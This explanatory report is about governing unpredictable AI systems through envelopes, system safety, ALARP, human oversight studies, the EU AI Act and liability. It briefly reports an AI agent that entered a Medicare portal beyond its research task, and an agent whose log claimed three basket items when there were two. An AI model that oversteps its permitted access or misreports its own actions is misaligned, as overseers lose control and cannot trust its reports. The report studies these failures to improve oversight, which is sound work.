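| High: a deep neural network that keeps learning | Developers in part, by testing and monitoring it constantly. Users have none | Developers, or their senior managers if the developers lack even partial control |

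Developers might lack control because their managers want to release a system before anyone has tested it properly. Senior managers cannot foresee the system's outputs any better than developers can, but they control the budget and the release date. Managers at every level are also responsible for the organisation around the system, including whether staff have the authority and means to report faults and get them fixed.

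Developers who expect to be held responsible for the results may choose a system they can control. Grote and colleagues cite a study of teams that built conversational software for Amazon's Alexa. The teams mostly used scripted rules instead of language models, and this kept the conversations socially acceptable.

Today's language models fit the table badly. Most stop learning once they are in use, which puts them in the middle row, but they can still surprise their developers, and an agent's memory may change its behaviour from week to week. It would make more sense to classify a system by how well people can predict and correct its behaviour than by whether it is still learning.

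The theory could also give people a reason to avoid control, if they answer only for what they control. Moving accountability up to senior managers partly prevents this, because somebody always decides to release or buy a system.

### Negotiating over control

No single party knows enough to decide well who gets which powers. Grote and colleagues therefore propose that developers, users and their managers govern a system jointly throughout its life, instead of one firm setting the rules for everyone.

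Negotiations can be distributive or integrative. In a distributive negotiation, each side treats the other's gain as its own loss, so everyone tries to get as much control and as little accountability as possible. In an integrative negotiation, the sides look for a deal that benefits both. For example, a benefits office wants test results for each type of claim, and its supplier wants fewer complaints. If the supplier shares the results and the office reports errors promptly, both may get what they want.

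The theory predicts that integrative negotiation is more likely if the parties share information and try to see each other's point of view, and that a shared norm of accountability will help even when one party is much more powerful. In one encouraging case, involving a tool for tracing Covid-19 contacts, the researchers and a public health agency consulted at length and chose a model that everyone involved could understand over slightly more accurate but far more complex ones.

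The prediction about powerful parties is the hardest to believe. Grote and colleagues themselves describe how Tesla frustrated an American regulator that wanted to know exactly how Autopilot worked. A small office that buys from a dominant supplier has less leverage than a regulator. Claimants have less still, and their interests enter the theory only through the assumption that they benefit when the other parties reduce the risks.

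The paper uses cases only to illustrate the theory's six propositions and leaves testing them to future research. The Danish software engineers' worry about answering for Claude's code fits the theory, which predicts stress when accountability exceeds control. But those engineers could read and change the code, and the study wasn't designed to test this theory. A proper test might compare offices that use the same model under different contracts. If the theory is right, offices whose staff can change the model's settings and must answer for the results should find and correct errors sooner.

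### Envelopes at the Danish Business Authority

For the most adaptive systems, Grote and colleagues recommend an operating envelope, which limits the inputs, outputs and settings within which a system may act. The idea comes from factories, where painted stripes often mark the area a robot's arm can reach. If people stay out of that area, the robot does not need to recognise them. Simplifying a robot's surroundings in this way is often easier than building a robot that can handle more complex ones.

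*Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) examines how the Danish Business Authority did something similar with machine learning. The agency has about 700 staff and keeps a register of about 809,000 companies. Between 2018 and 2020, the researchers held 21 interviews with 14 people, including everyone in the agency's machine-learning laboratory, and examined eight projects, such as models for detecting fraud among newly registered companies. One of the researchers was doing a doctorate half funded by the agency, which gave the team unusually good access but also a possible reason to see the agency favourably.

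The philosopher Scott Robbins had already described five kinds of envelope. The researchers found four of them at the agency.

| Envelope | What it limits | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The situations a system meets | A filter rejects images that are not documents | An extra screening step |
| Training data | What a model learns from | Models learn only when staff retrain them | Regular work for data scientists and caseworkers, and models that go out of date in between |
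| Input | The sources and quality of incoming data | Software straightens photographs of identity documents | Extra processing, and time spent finding out what the model is sensitive to |
| Output | What a system may produce or do | A model reports how likely it is that a document is signed, and doubtful cases go to caseworkers | Caseworkers' time |
| Function | The purposes people may use a system for | Not observed at the agency, probably because the law already fixed each system's purpose | Useful applications given up |

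The agency added the document filter after an outside evaluator showed the signature model a picture of a wooden toy animal and the model classified it as a signed document. The model had learned only from black-and-white documents, so its output for anything else was unpredictable. The filter did not improve the model's handling of other images, but it kept them from reaching the model.

Envelopes let the agency use some models that nobody could fully explain. The signature model is a neural network, but a caseworker can check its answer by looking at the page. If a company asks why the agency rejected its form, the caseworker can say the signature is missing without mentioning the network. This works much less well for a fraud score, because nobody can see fraud by looking at a form.

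The agency also loosened the coupling, in Perrow's terms, by dividing the work among small models that run separately, so that an error in one is less likely to spread. Caseworkers could adjust some models' thresholds or "mute" a model. They muted one whose output they found useless, and the laboratory took it down for retraining.

Asatiani and colleagues did not measure whether envelopes reduced errors and could not follow the long-term effects. They also warn organisations not to use an envelope as an excuse for choosing an opaque model, because a simpler one that people can understand may be just as accurate.

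An envelope also depends on someone's belief about where the model works. The toy animal was an easy case because anyone can see it is not a document. A document in an unfamiliar layout might pass the filter and still confuse the model. The agency would then have made the same kind of mistake as Boeing's engineers.

### What an envelope would cost the benefits office

The benefits office's model decides 10,000 claims a month and makes 200 errors. Suppose 7,000 of the claims are of familiar kinds, on which the model is wrong only 1 per cent of the time. The office limits the model to these and gives the other 3,000 to staff. The model now makes 70 errors. If staff are wrong 3 per cent of the time, they make 90, and the total falls from 200 to 160.

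At ten minutes per claim, the staff need 500 hours a month, or 12.5 hours for each error avoided. People with unusual claims will probably also wait longer for a decision.

The result depends heavily on how accurate the staff are. Before the change, the model must have made 130 errors on the 3,000 unfamiliar claims, a rate of about 4.3 per cent. If the staff's error rate on these claims is higher, the envelope increases the number of errors.

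| Staff error rate | Staff errors | Model errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| 3% | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| 4.3% | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| 5% | 150 | 70 | 220 |

The office should therefore measure its staff's error rate before committing, especially since 500 extra hours of work could tire staff and make them less accurate.

An envelope can also protect people from problems that nobody has foreseen. In the earlier example, a software update raised the error rate for 200 people with foreign pensions to 12 per cent. If the office had classed their claims as familiar, the model would have made 24 errors on them. If it had given the claims to staff, the update would not have affected them, and staff would have made six errors at a rate of 3 per cent. The office could have done this without foreseeing the fault, as long as it recognised that the model had seen few claims like these.

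Whoever decides which cases to leave to a model has to answer for that decision. Nobody at the office could have predicted which of the 10,000 claims the model would get wrong, but a manager decided that 7,000 of them were familiar enough to leave to it. A tribunal can ask what evidence the manager had, whether anyone consulted the caseworkers, and why the manager did not set the boundary elsewhere. Grote and colleagues recommend that control and accountability match, and here they do, because the manager both sets the boundary and answers for it.

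### Whether envelopes work for general-purpose agents

The inputs of a general-purpose agent are much harder to set limits on. An office buys one partly so that staff can give it tasks nobody listed in advance, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) warns that such agents may behave unexpectedly in unanticipated contexts. Recent proposals therefore mostly limit what an agent may do. For example, the envelope in *AI-GRACE* (2026) lists permitted and prohibited actions, the accounts and tools the agent may use, how long its mandate lasts, and when it must refer a matter to a person.

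*AI-GRACE* also requires three things before deployment: evidence that the technology can do the job, permission under the law and the organisation's own rules, and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk. None of these can replace another. For example, a supplier's excellent test results do not show that the office may legally let an agent stop payments, or that any manager has accepted responsibility for the remaining risk.

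The envelope has to cover combinations of actions as well as individual ones. An agent allowed to make payments of up to £50 could make 2,000 of them in an afternoon and spend £100,000 without breaking its limit. An agent allowed to read claimants' files and send emails could disclose their medical records by email. The office can easily cap total spending, but it is unlikely to think of every harmful combination, for the reason Perrow gave about the parts of a power plant.

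*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes an agent that acts alone inside its envelope, asks at the edge, and refers the matter to someone else or does nothing outside it. Often nobody can say for certain whether an action is inside, because the agent has to interpret instructions in ordinary language. The proposed rule is that the agent may take an action $a$ only if

$$\Pr(a \text{ is authorised}) \ge \alpha(R(a))$$

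where $R(a)$ measures how serious the action is and the threshold $\alpha$ never falls as seriousness rises. The office might require 90 per cent for drafting a letter and 99.9 per cent for stopping a payment. An agent that was 97 per cent sure could then write the letter but would have to ask about the payment.

This rule is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' confidence was often a poor guide to which tasks they had got right, so an agent might be most confident of its authority when it has misread its instructions. For serious actions, it is safer to have separate software enforce the limit, for example by blocking the agent's access to the payment system so that it cannot stop a payment however confident it is.

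The type of limit also matters. OpenAI's agent was researching medical spending when it got into the Medicare portal. A limit on research topics would probably have allowed that task, but a list of permitted websites might have kept the agent out of the portal.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes testing an agent against its envelope and issuing a certificate that applies only to the version tested. This would stop an office from relying on old evidence after an update, but if the supplier updates the agent every few weeks, the office would need a new certificate each time.

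Even a well-enforced envelope covers only one organisation's agents. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings. One organisation may govern all the agents, several may share a set of rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. In the last two, failures can come from interactions that no single organisation can control. For the open internet, Reid and colleagues consider either restricting what an agent may do or leaving it general-purpose and relying on many bodies to govern it together. An organisation can carry out only the first option alone, and tighter restrictions remove more of the flexibility it bought the agent for.

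### Preparing for surprises

Some surprises will get past any envelope, so staff need to be good at noticing and handling them. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick and his colleague Kathleen Sutcliffe described how high-reliability organisations do this. Their five practices could look like this in the benefits office:

- Preoccupation with failure. Staff investigate one odd score even when the monthly total looks normal.
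- Reluctance to simplify. A manager who hears that the errors are "just bad data" asks what made the data bad.
- Sensitivity to operations. Managers know how caseworkers actually use the model, including which boxes they avoid ticking.
- Commitment to resilience. Staff rehearse running the office without the model, so that switching it off is a realistic option.
- Deference to expertise. If a junior caseworker knows most about foreign pensions, she decides what happens to those claims.

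Dietterich adds that people in such organisations practise combining familiar procedures in new ways so that they can improvise when something unfamiliar happens. The approach is attractive for unpredictable systems because a team can get better at improvising without knowing what situations it will face.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* explains how these organisations try to resolve a dilemma in Perrow's theory, which seems to call for both central and local control. They let people on the spot make decisions but give everyone the same training and priorities. The paper also lists limited trial-and-error learning among their traits. An aircraft carrier's crew, for example, cannot learn by crashing planes. AI companies are very different, because software firms routinely release a product and then fix what goes wrong. Even if the benefits office adopted all five practices, it could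 still depend on a supplier that uses its customers to test its products.

Spare staff and rehearsals are also expensive, and they look wasteful in a year when nothing goes wrong. The skills may be hard to keep. If the model decides the 7,000 easiest claims, recruits will have fewer chances to learn what a normal claim looks like, which they need to know to recognise an abnormal one.

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) looks to organisations like these for ways to manage AI agents. Some of this should transfer easily, since boredom doesn't make software worse at checking other software. But agents built on the same model may miss the same errors. Two independent checkers that each miss 5 per cent of errors would together miss only 0.25 per cent, but if the second is a copy of the first, together they may still miss nearly 5 per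 cent.

### Designing the system so that errors do less harm

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson thinks organisations should aim for safety rather than reliability. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of her lessons to AI, beginning with "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." For example, a fraud-detection model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time is unsafe if each mistake leaves a family without money for rent. A much less accurate model could be safe if a flag only led to a letter asking for a payslip.

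System safety therefore starts with the harm and works backwards. In the benefits office, it might go like this:

1. Identify the hazard, which is a state of the whole system that would lead to harm in the worst conditions. Here it is a claimant who has no income while the office checks a flag. If she also has no savings, she could be evicted.
2. Turn the hazard into a constraint, such as a rule that payments continue until the claimant has had a chance to reply and a caseworker has read the reply.
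3. Decide what will enforce the constraint. The payment software could refuse to stop a payment without a record of the reply, and the law could give claimants a right of appeal.
4. Check that whoever runs the process has a clear goal, the power to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an accurate understanding of how the process works.
5. Watch for signs that the protections are weakening.

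The constraint limits the harm from a wrong flag whatever caused it, so the office does not have to foresee which claims the model will get wrong. The office does have to foresee the hazard, but that is much easier because anyone who has lived on benefits could describe it. The constraint would also apply if the office replaced the model with an AI agent.

Dobbe uses the conditions in the fourth step to analyse the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly by using a risk-classification system. The system used illegitimate data to inform decisions, did not account for the effect of a false accusation on a family, and had no safeguards to prevent false accusations. A more accurate system would have led to fewer false accusations, but each one could still have been just as devastating.

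The fifth step guards against the kind of drift Vaughan described at NASA. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that such drift is predictable, particularly when organisations are trying to save money, so managers can look out for it. Suppose the benefits office is short of staff and, every quarter, widens the model's boundary to take in another 500 claims a month. After six quarters, the model will again be deciding all 10,000, although no one decided to abandon the envelope. Requiring fresh error figures before anyone widens the boundary would make this less likely.

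Leveson also says that blame is the enemy of safety, which seems to conflict with Grote and colleagues' view that accountability motivates people. Dobbe recommends an approach from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who would separate incident investigations from performance reviews, tell staff beforehand how their actions will be judged, and let them appeal. A caseworker would still have to explain what she did, but she could admit a mistake without expecting to lose her job. This resolves most of the conflict for junior staff, but it is less convincing when a senior manager has knowingly removed a safeguard to save money.

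Dobbe acknowledges that AI's flexibility makes it hard to describe the process accurately enough for this kind of analysis. An analyst can list the hazards of a fraud model, but this is harder for a general-purpose agent that may answer letters one day and change bank details the next. The analysis also gives power to whoever draws it up. If only managers take part, they may count a missed fraud as a hazard but overlook a claimant left with no income, so Dobbe wants the people at risk to have a say in the design.

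There is little evidence yet of how well the approach works for AI. For *Toward Sociotechnical AI* (2024), Dobbe and Wolters interviewed people who build, use or audit machine-learning systems in two real cases, as part of a study centred on the financial industry. They found that the usual procedures for running such systems concentrated on the technical parts and left out much of the setting in which people used them. They proposed guidelines based on system safety but did not test them. Their research also predates the generative AI boom that began in late 2022. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of general-purpose AI backed by more than 30 countries.

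### How much risk to leave

None of these methods removes all the risk, so an organisation has to decide when it has done enough. Taddeo and colleagues suggest adapting the safety engineering rule that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In British law the idea goes back to a 1949 case about a miner killed by falling rock. Under this rule, an employer has to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove.

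ALARP is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose an hour of staff time costs the benefits office £30, so that the envelope costs £15,000 a month, and each of the 40 errors it prevents would have done £300 of harm, or £12,000 in all. On an ordinary comparison the office would reject the envelope because it costs £3,000 more than it saves, but under ALARP the office would probably have to adopt it, since £15,000 is not grossly more than £12,000.

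Taddeo and colleagues make eight recommendations for national security in their report, and ALARP (keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable") is among their suggestions. They want rules to apply to the whole team of people and machines, with shared standards for assembling it and audits of its performance. They also want certification schemes to assess how predictable an AI system is. Anyone deciding whether to use a system should, in their view, allow for the chance that it will do something unforeseen, including the effects on human rights. They would accept less risk from systems that support more serious decisions.

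ALARP is difficult to apply to an unpredictable system because the calculation needs an estimate of the risk, which the organisation lacks. The office's figure of 40 errors depends on next month's claims resembling last month's and on the supplier not changing the model. Taddeo and colleagues accept that an ALARP framework alone would not be enough to identify and reduce the risks of unpredictability, and call for further policy, guidance and training.

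An organisation can make some comparisons without a precise estimate of how often its model will fail. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) points out that existing practice has risks too, so an organisation should weigh a model's likely errors against those of the method it would replace. Even an organisation with no idea of the failure rate can identify which precautions similar organisations take and explain why it has left any of them out.

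The word "reasonably" gives whoever applies the rule a lot of discretion. The benefits office pays for the precautions while claimants suffer most of the harm, so it has an incentive to undervalue the harm from a wrongly stopped payment. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* argues that such judgements need civic legitimacy, through guidance or involvement from regulators and meaningful input from the people affected. Claimants might say that £300 is far too little for a month without money.

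What is reasonable also changes as people learn more. Suppose a caseworker discovers that the model is now wrong about 12 per cent of the foreign pensioners it handles. Giving those 200 claims to staff would take about 33 hours a month and prevent 18 errors, which is less than two hours per error prevented. The office could hardly have known to single out that group before the fault was discovered, but it would have no good reason to leave those claims with the model afterwards.

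## What human oversight can and cannot do

Many laws and company policies rely on people to notice and correct an AI system's mistakes. A caseworker might discover, for example, that a model keeps getting foreign pensions wrong. In experiments, however, people often miss an AI system's mistakes, even when their task includes checking its work.

### Before the harm and after it

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, which regulators often use interchangeably. Control prevents failures by intervening before or while a system acts. Oversight mostly comes afterwards, or at the level of management and policy, and is meant to detect failures, repair the damage, or give people a reason to prevent the next one. For example, a caseworker who has to approve each decision before it takes effect exercises control, while an auditor who reads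 last month's decisions exercises oversight.

Control can stop a failure that somebody defined in advance, such as a payment above a limit, or one that a person can recognise in time. A car's fuel injection, for example, runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers build the limits into the machine.

Human oversight can catch failures that nobody defined in advance, including some that become visible only across many cases. By then they have usually done some harm, so oversight works best where an organisation can undo it. A bank that discovers a fraudulent transfer soon enough can reverse it. A benefits office can repay a claimant whose money it wrongly stopped, but if she lost her flat as a result, it cannot easily get the flat back for her.

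Even oversight before launch depends on control, because testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses prevent failures only if somebody then changes the system. Neither oversight nor control helps with a failure that nobody recognises as one.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation", drawing on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job partly because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the parts they could not automate and ask them to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The cases that remain are rare and hard, and operators who no longer do the routine work get out of practice, so they become less prepared to step in as the automation improves.

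Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same is happening with AI agents. An agent that keeps asking for permission causes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Relying on the agent also weakens the skills users need to judge its work. They want deployers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and make sure they keep practising the underlying job. Some of their evidence on lost skills comes from people using AI for other tasks, such as writing essays, so it supports the claim about agents only indirectly.

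### How often people correct wrong advice

In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly could not do what the policies expected of them, and that the policies gave false reassurance about flawed systems. Experiments now give a better idea of the problem's size.

One of the clearest measured automation bias in 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives these figures:

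| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, so the drop includes the loss of useful help. The experimenters also invented the suggestions, and users might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong so often.

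Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether people filter out discrimination by AI systems. They asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking, in Italy and Germany, to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI system or a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whichever system it came from. They often disagreed with the advice, but this did not protect the people whom the biased system treated unfairly. A single recommendation to reject a woman can look reasonable, so someone who decides one case at a time may never see the pattern of bias. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it.

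The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

One trial, however, offers some evidence that doctors in a real clinic do not copy a chatbot's assessments wholesale. The chatbot helped patients move from primary to specialist care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The result does not show whether doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes, which is an overseer's job.

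### Checking the work of agents

Someone reviewing an agent's work has more to read than a radiologist checking one suggestion. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a defect that the automatic checks caught in two, and contained a "silent" defect that they missed in two. The researchers had told everyone that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

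Participants readily noticed the visible failures but found and fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five, so a manager would have learned almost nothing by asking them whether they were sure.

Beginner reviewers resolved 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though each group had only six or seven people. The overall rate rose from 28 per cent in the first half of the session to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions turned out. Recent failures may have kept them alert. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. That sample is very small, but if the effect is real, human oversight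 is likely to be weaker in offices where hundreds of correct decisions separate one error from the next.

Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking an agent that uses a web browser. In an early test, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log recorded three items added to the basket and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. The researchers then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tried it found errors faster, but their final accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had taken a reasonable approach.

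These were small studies of people doing set tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking exercises that differ from what overseers do at work. A professional who knows her own firm's software might do better than a volunteer in a laboratory, but she would also meet errors much less often and have other things to do.

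### What checking 7,000 decisions achieves

Suppose the benefits office asks staff to check all 7,000 decisions that its model makes each month. At three minutes each, this takes 350 hours. The model is wrong 1 per cent of the time, so it makes 70 errors a month, and a reviewer sees one about every five hours. If the reviewers catch half of them, which is better than the programmers did, 35 errors remain.

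Catching each error takes ten hours of checking, which costs £300 at £30 an hour. The office assumed that an average error does £300 of harm, so the checking barely pays for itself even if the reviewers make no mistakes. But they will wrongly overturn some of the 6,930 correct decisions in the pile. If they overturn one in 100 of these, they create 69 new errors while removing 35, and claimants would be better off without the review. The review reduces errors only if the reviewers wrongly overturn fewer than about one correct decision in 200.

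Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure of supervision: coverage multiplied by detection and remediation. In the benefits office, coverage is the share of decisions that somebody checks, detection is the share of errors the reviewers recognise, and remediation is the share of recognised errors that the office corrects in time. If reviewers check every decision, recognise half the errors and get four-fifths of those corrected, the measure is 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the office corrects 28 errors out of 70. If reviewers have no authority to overrule the model, remediation is zero, so the measure is zero however carefully they read.

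Most offices would not know their detection rate. This office could find out by adding 70 decisions with known errors to the review queue each month, while making sure none reached a claimant. Reviewers would then come across an error every two and a half hours instead of every five, which might also keep them more alert.

The office could also check fewer decisions more carefully. If half the errors, 35, were among 700 decisions that it could identify as doubtful, staff could spend 15 minutes on each, or 175 hours in all. If they caught 80 per cent of those errors, they would find 28, nearly as many as before in half the time. But identifying the 700 decisions would be difficult. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' confidence was often a poor guide to which of their answers were wrong.

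### "A human makes the final decision"

Organisations often defend an AI system by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. Humans also made every final decision in the mammography and hiring experiments. But the fact that a person acted last does not show that they had a realistic chance of deciding differently.

To judge that, a tribunal would need to know how long the person had, what they could see besides the system's output, and what happened to colleagues who overruled the system. The person's rate of agreement with the system would not be enough. The benefits model is right 99 per cent of the time, so a reviewer who agrees with it 99 per cent of the time may be catching nearly every error or may have stopped reading.

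Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve what a computer has already decided can provide only a "veneer of human oversight", and that putting a person in the loop of an autonomous weapon does not prevent its mistaken use. Naming a reviewer as the decision-maker when she could not have caught the error makes her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Leaving an automated system unchecked can be much worse. In 2016 the Australian government introduced Robodebt, which automatically compared welfare recipients' records with their annual tax assessments and demanded money back from anyone who could not disprove the debt. Many of its calculations were wrong, and the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. According to *Accountable AI* (Constantino, 2025), the court found that the government had relied on the system blindly, with no human check on its accuracy.

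Checking a small random sample of debts could have exposed the problem with Robodebt without a reviewer for every letter. If one debt in five was wrong, someone who carefully checked 20 chosen at random would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one error. People reading quickly are poor at finding one error in 100, but a few careful checks can expose a fault that affects a large share of cases. The checks help only if someone has the authority to act on the results.

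### What the European Union will require

The EU's AI Act divides the duty of human oversight between the provider, who builds a high-risk system, and the deployer, who uses it. The table summarises the main requirements in the European Commission's *Article 14* and *Article 26* pages, which reproduce the law.

| What overseers need | Provider's duty (Article 14) | Deployer's duty (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
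| Understanding | Enable them to grasp the system's limits, interpret its output and notice unexpected performance | Choose people with the necessary competence and training |
| Power to overrule | Enable them to disregard or reverse an output | Give them the necessary authority and support |
| Power to stop | Provide a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a safe halt | Suspend the system if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and inform the provider and the regulator |

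Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Constantino argues that the two articles make sense only together. Caseworkers need a system they can understand and override, which depends on the provider, and permission to intervene, which depends on the deployer.

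These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists some systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk, so a benefits office in an EU country might well have to comply. But in 2026 the EU postponed the rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and public services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. One reason for the delay is late technical standards. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, after missing two deadlines. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the EU for delaying the rules without fixing what is wrong with the Act.

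Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but the experiments suggest that awareness will not be enough. Dissanayake and colleagues warned their participants about the limits of the automatic checks, and most silent defects still got through. Article 14 also does not specify what share of errors an overseer should catch. A provider could supply clear instructions and a working stop button, and a deployer could appoint a trained reviewer, without either measuring whether the reviewer finds any errors.

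### Whether more rules can mean less control

Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, makes a more radical criticism, which is that regulation can reduce an organisation's real control over its AI systems. The argument has four parts:

- Authority fragments. The legal, compliance, security and ethics teams each supervise part of the system, and nobody is in charge of all of it.
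- Some of the new bodies are symbolic, like an ethics committee that can advise against a launch but cannot stop it.
- Control moves outside. To meet the rules, the organisation buys more tools and services from suppliers whose work it cannot inspect.
- Layers of approval, and fear of liability, slow everyone down when something goes wrong.

Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office reports a serious fault, and five teams must agree in turn before anyone can switch the model off. If each team takes two working days, the model runs for another ten and, at 350 decisions a day, decides another 3,500 claims. A sensible manager with the authority to switch it off alone might have done so that afternoon.

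Frimpong presents this as a hypothesis for others to test, and does not oppose regulation. The claim about causes is the weak point, because organisations buy AI from outside suppliers when it is cheaper or better than what they could build, and would lose control that way even without regulation. Large, complicated organisations may also attract more rules and be slower to act for reasons unrelated to those rules. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by comparing similar offices that use the same supplier under different rules, and measuring how long each takes to halt a system after the first report of a fault.

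The effect of regulation also depends on what a rule requires. A rule that requires another committee may well spread authority more thinly. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers authority and to suspend a system that may present a risk, which should have the opposite effect. Robodebt shows what an organisation may do when nothing forces it to check. A regulator could require most of Frimpong's own remedies, including a clear power of veto, access to technical information and contractual rights to audit suppliers. The hypothesis is therefore a better argument against rules that create duties without powers than against more rules.

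### Audits and the right to stop

If a lone reviewer is a weak safeguard, an organisation can give institutions some of the responsibility for oversight. Green proposed that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned, before submitting the case to public review. The agency would then bear the burden of proof instead of the reviewer. The benefits office could gather this evidence by running a trial with planted errors.

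An independent audit can find patterns that someone checking one case at a time would miss. Suppose auditors take 50 decisions from each of ten groups of claimants every quarter and spend half an hour on each decision. This takes 250 hours, or about 83 a month, compared with 350 a month for checking everything quickly. If the model gets 12 per cent of foreign pensioners' cases wrong, the auditors can expect to find about six errors in that group each quarter, compared with about one every two quarters at the usual error rate of 1 per cent. They would not need to suspect a problem with foreign pensions beforehand, but foreign pensioners would have to be one of the ten groups. The audit would leave most individual errors uncorrected, so claimants would still need a quick way to appeal.

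Auditors can examine only what an organisation has recorded and will show them. Manheim and Homewood point out that outside review may be necessary because firms have reasons to hide failures, or at least not to look hard for them. They also see a case against settlements that keep accidents secret, because other firms could have learned from those accidents.

Somebody must then be able to act on what the auditors find. A right to stop the system is the most direct power, but it can be hard to use. If the office switched off its model, staff would have to decide 7,000 more claims a month, which would take almost 1,170 hours at ten minutes each. A manager without those staff hours will hesitate to switch it off, and may persuade herself to wait for more evidence.

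The office can make it easier to stop the model by deciding beforehand what will happen after a stop. Article 14 refers to a halt "in a safe state", which for a claimant with no savings means that payments continue. The office could let any senior caseworker suspend the model's power to stop payments. It would then keep paying existing claimants and require a manager to review the suspension within a day. Some people would receive money they were not entitled to, and the office might not recover all of it. But a caseworker who suspected a fault could act without first having to prove it.

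## Legal liability for behaviour nobody foresaw

Stopping a faulty system protects others from harm, but people it has already harmed may want compensation. Whether they get any can depend on whether anyone could have foreseen the system's behaviour, and some legal rules give foreseeability much more weight than others.

Foreseeability matters most in negligence, the usual form of fault-based liability. The victim has to prove that the defendant took less care than it should have and that this caused the harm. Nobody can take precautions against a danger they had no reason to expect, so a defendant that could not reasonably have foreseen the harm will usually escape liability.

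Strict liability starts from the idea that people who do something risky for their own purposes should pay if it goes wrong, however careful they were. The victim only has to show that the risk led to the harm. Product liability is a variant in which the maker pays for harm caused by a defective product. The victim has to prove the defect, but not that the maker was careless.

### A robot and a pram

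*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical fleet of robots that clean a city's pedestrian streets. Someone parks a colourful pram in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern. A robot fails to recognise the pram as an obstacle and runs into it, slightly injuring the baby.

One explanation they consider is a software update. Earlier versions of the robot had left areas dirty because they kept detecting obstacles that weren't there. The supplier of the vision software therefore raised the confidence the robot needed before it treated something as real. The robot detected the pram, but with too little confidence to stop.

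Suppose this is what happened and everyone had been careful. The supplier had tested the update on thousands of street scenes. The contractor running the robots had installed it correctly and supervised them properly, but nobody had considered that a pram might match a banner.

| Rule | What the family must prove | Who pays | Does it matter that nobody foresaw the collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody was careless, and this caused the injury | Probably nobody, so the family bears the cost | Yes, if a reasonable firm would not have foreseen the danger |
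| Strict liability for operators | The robot's operation caused the injury | The contractor | Hardly at all |
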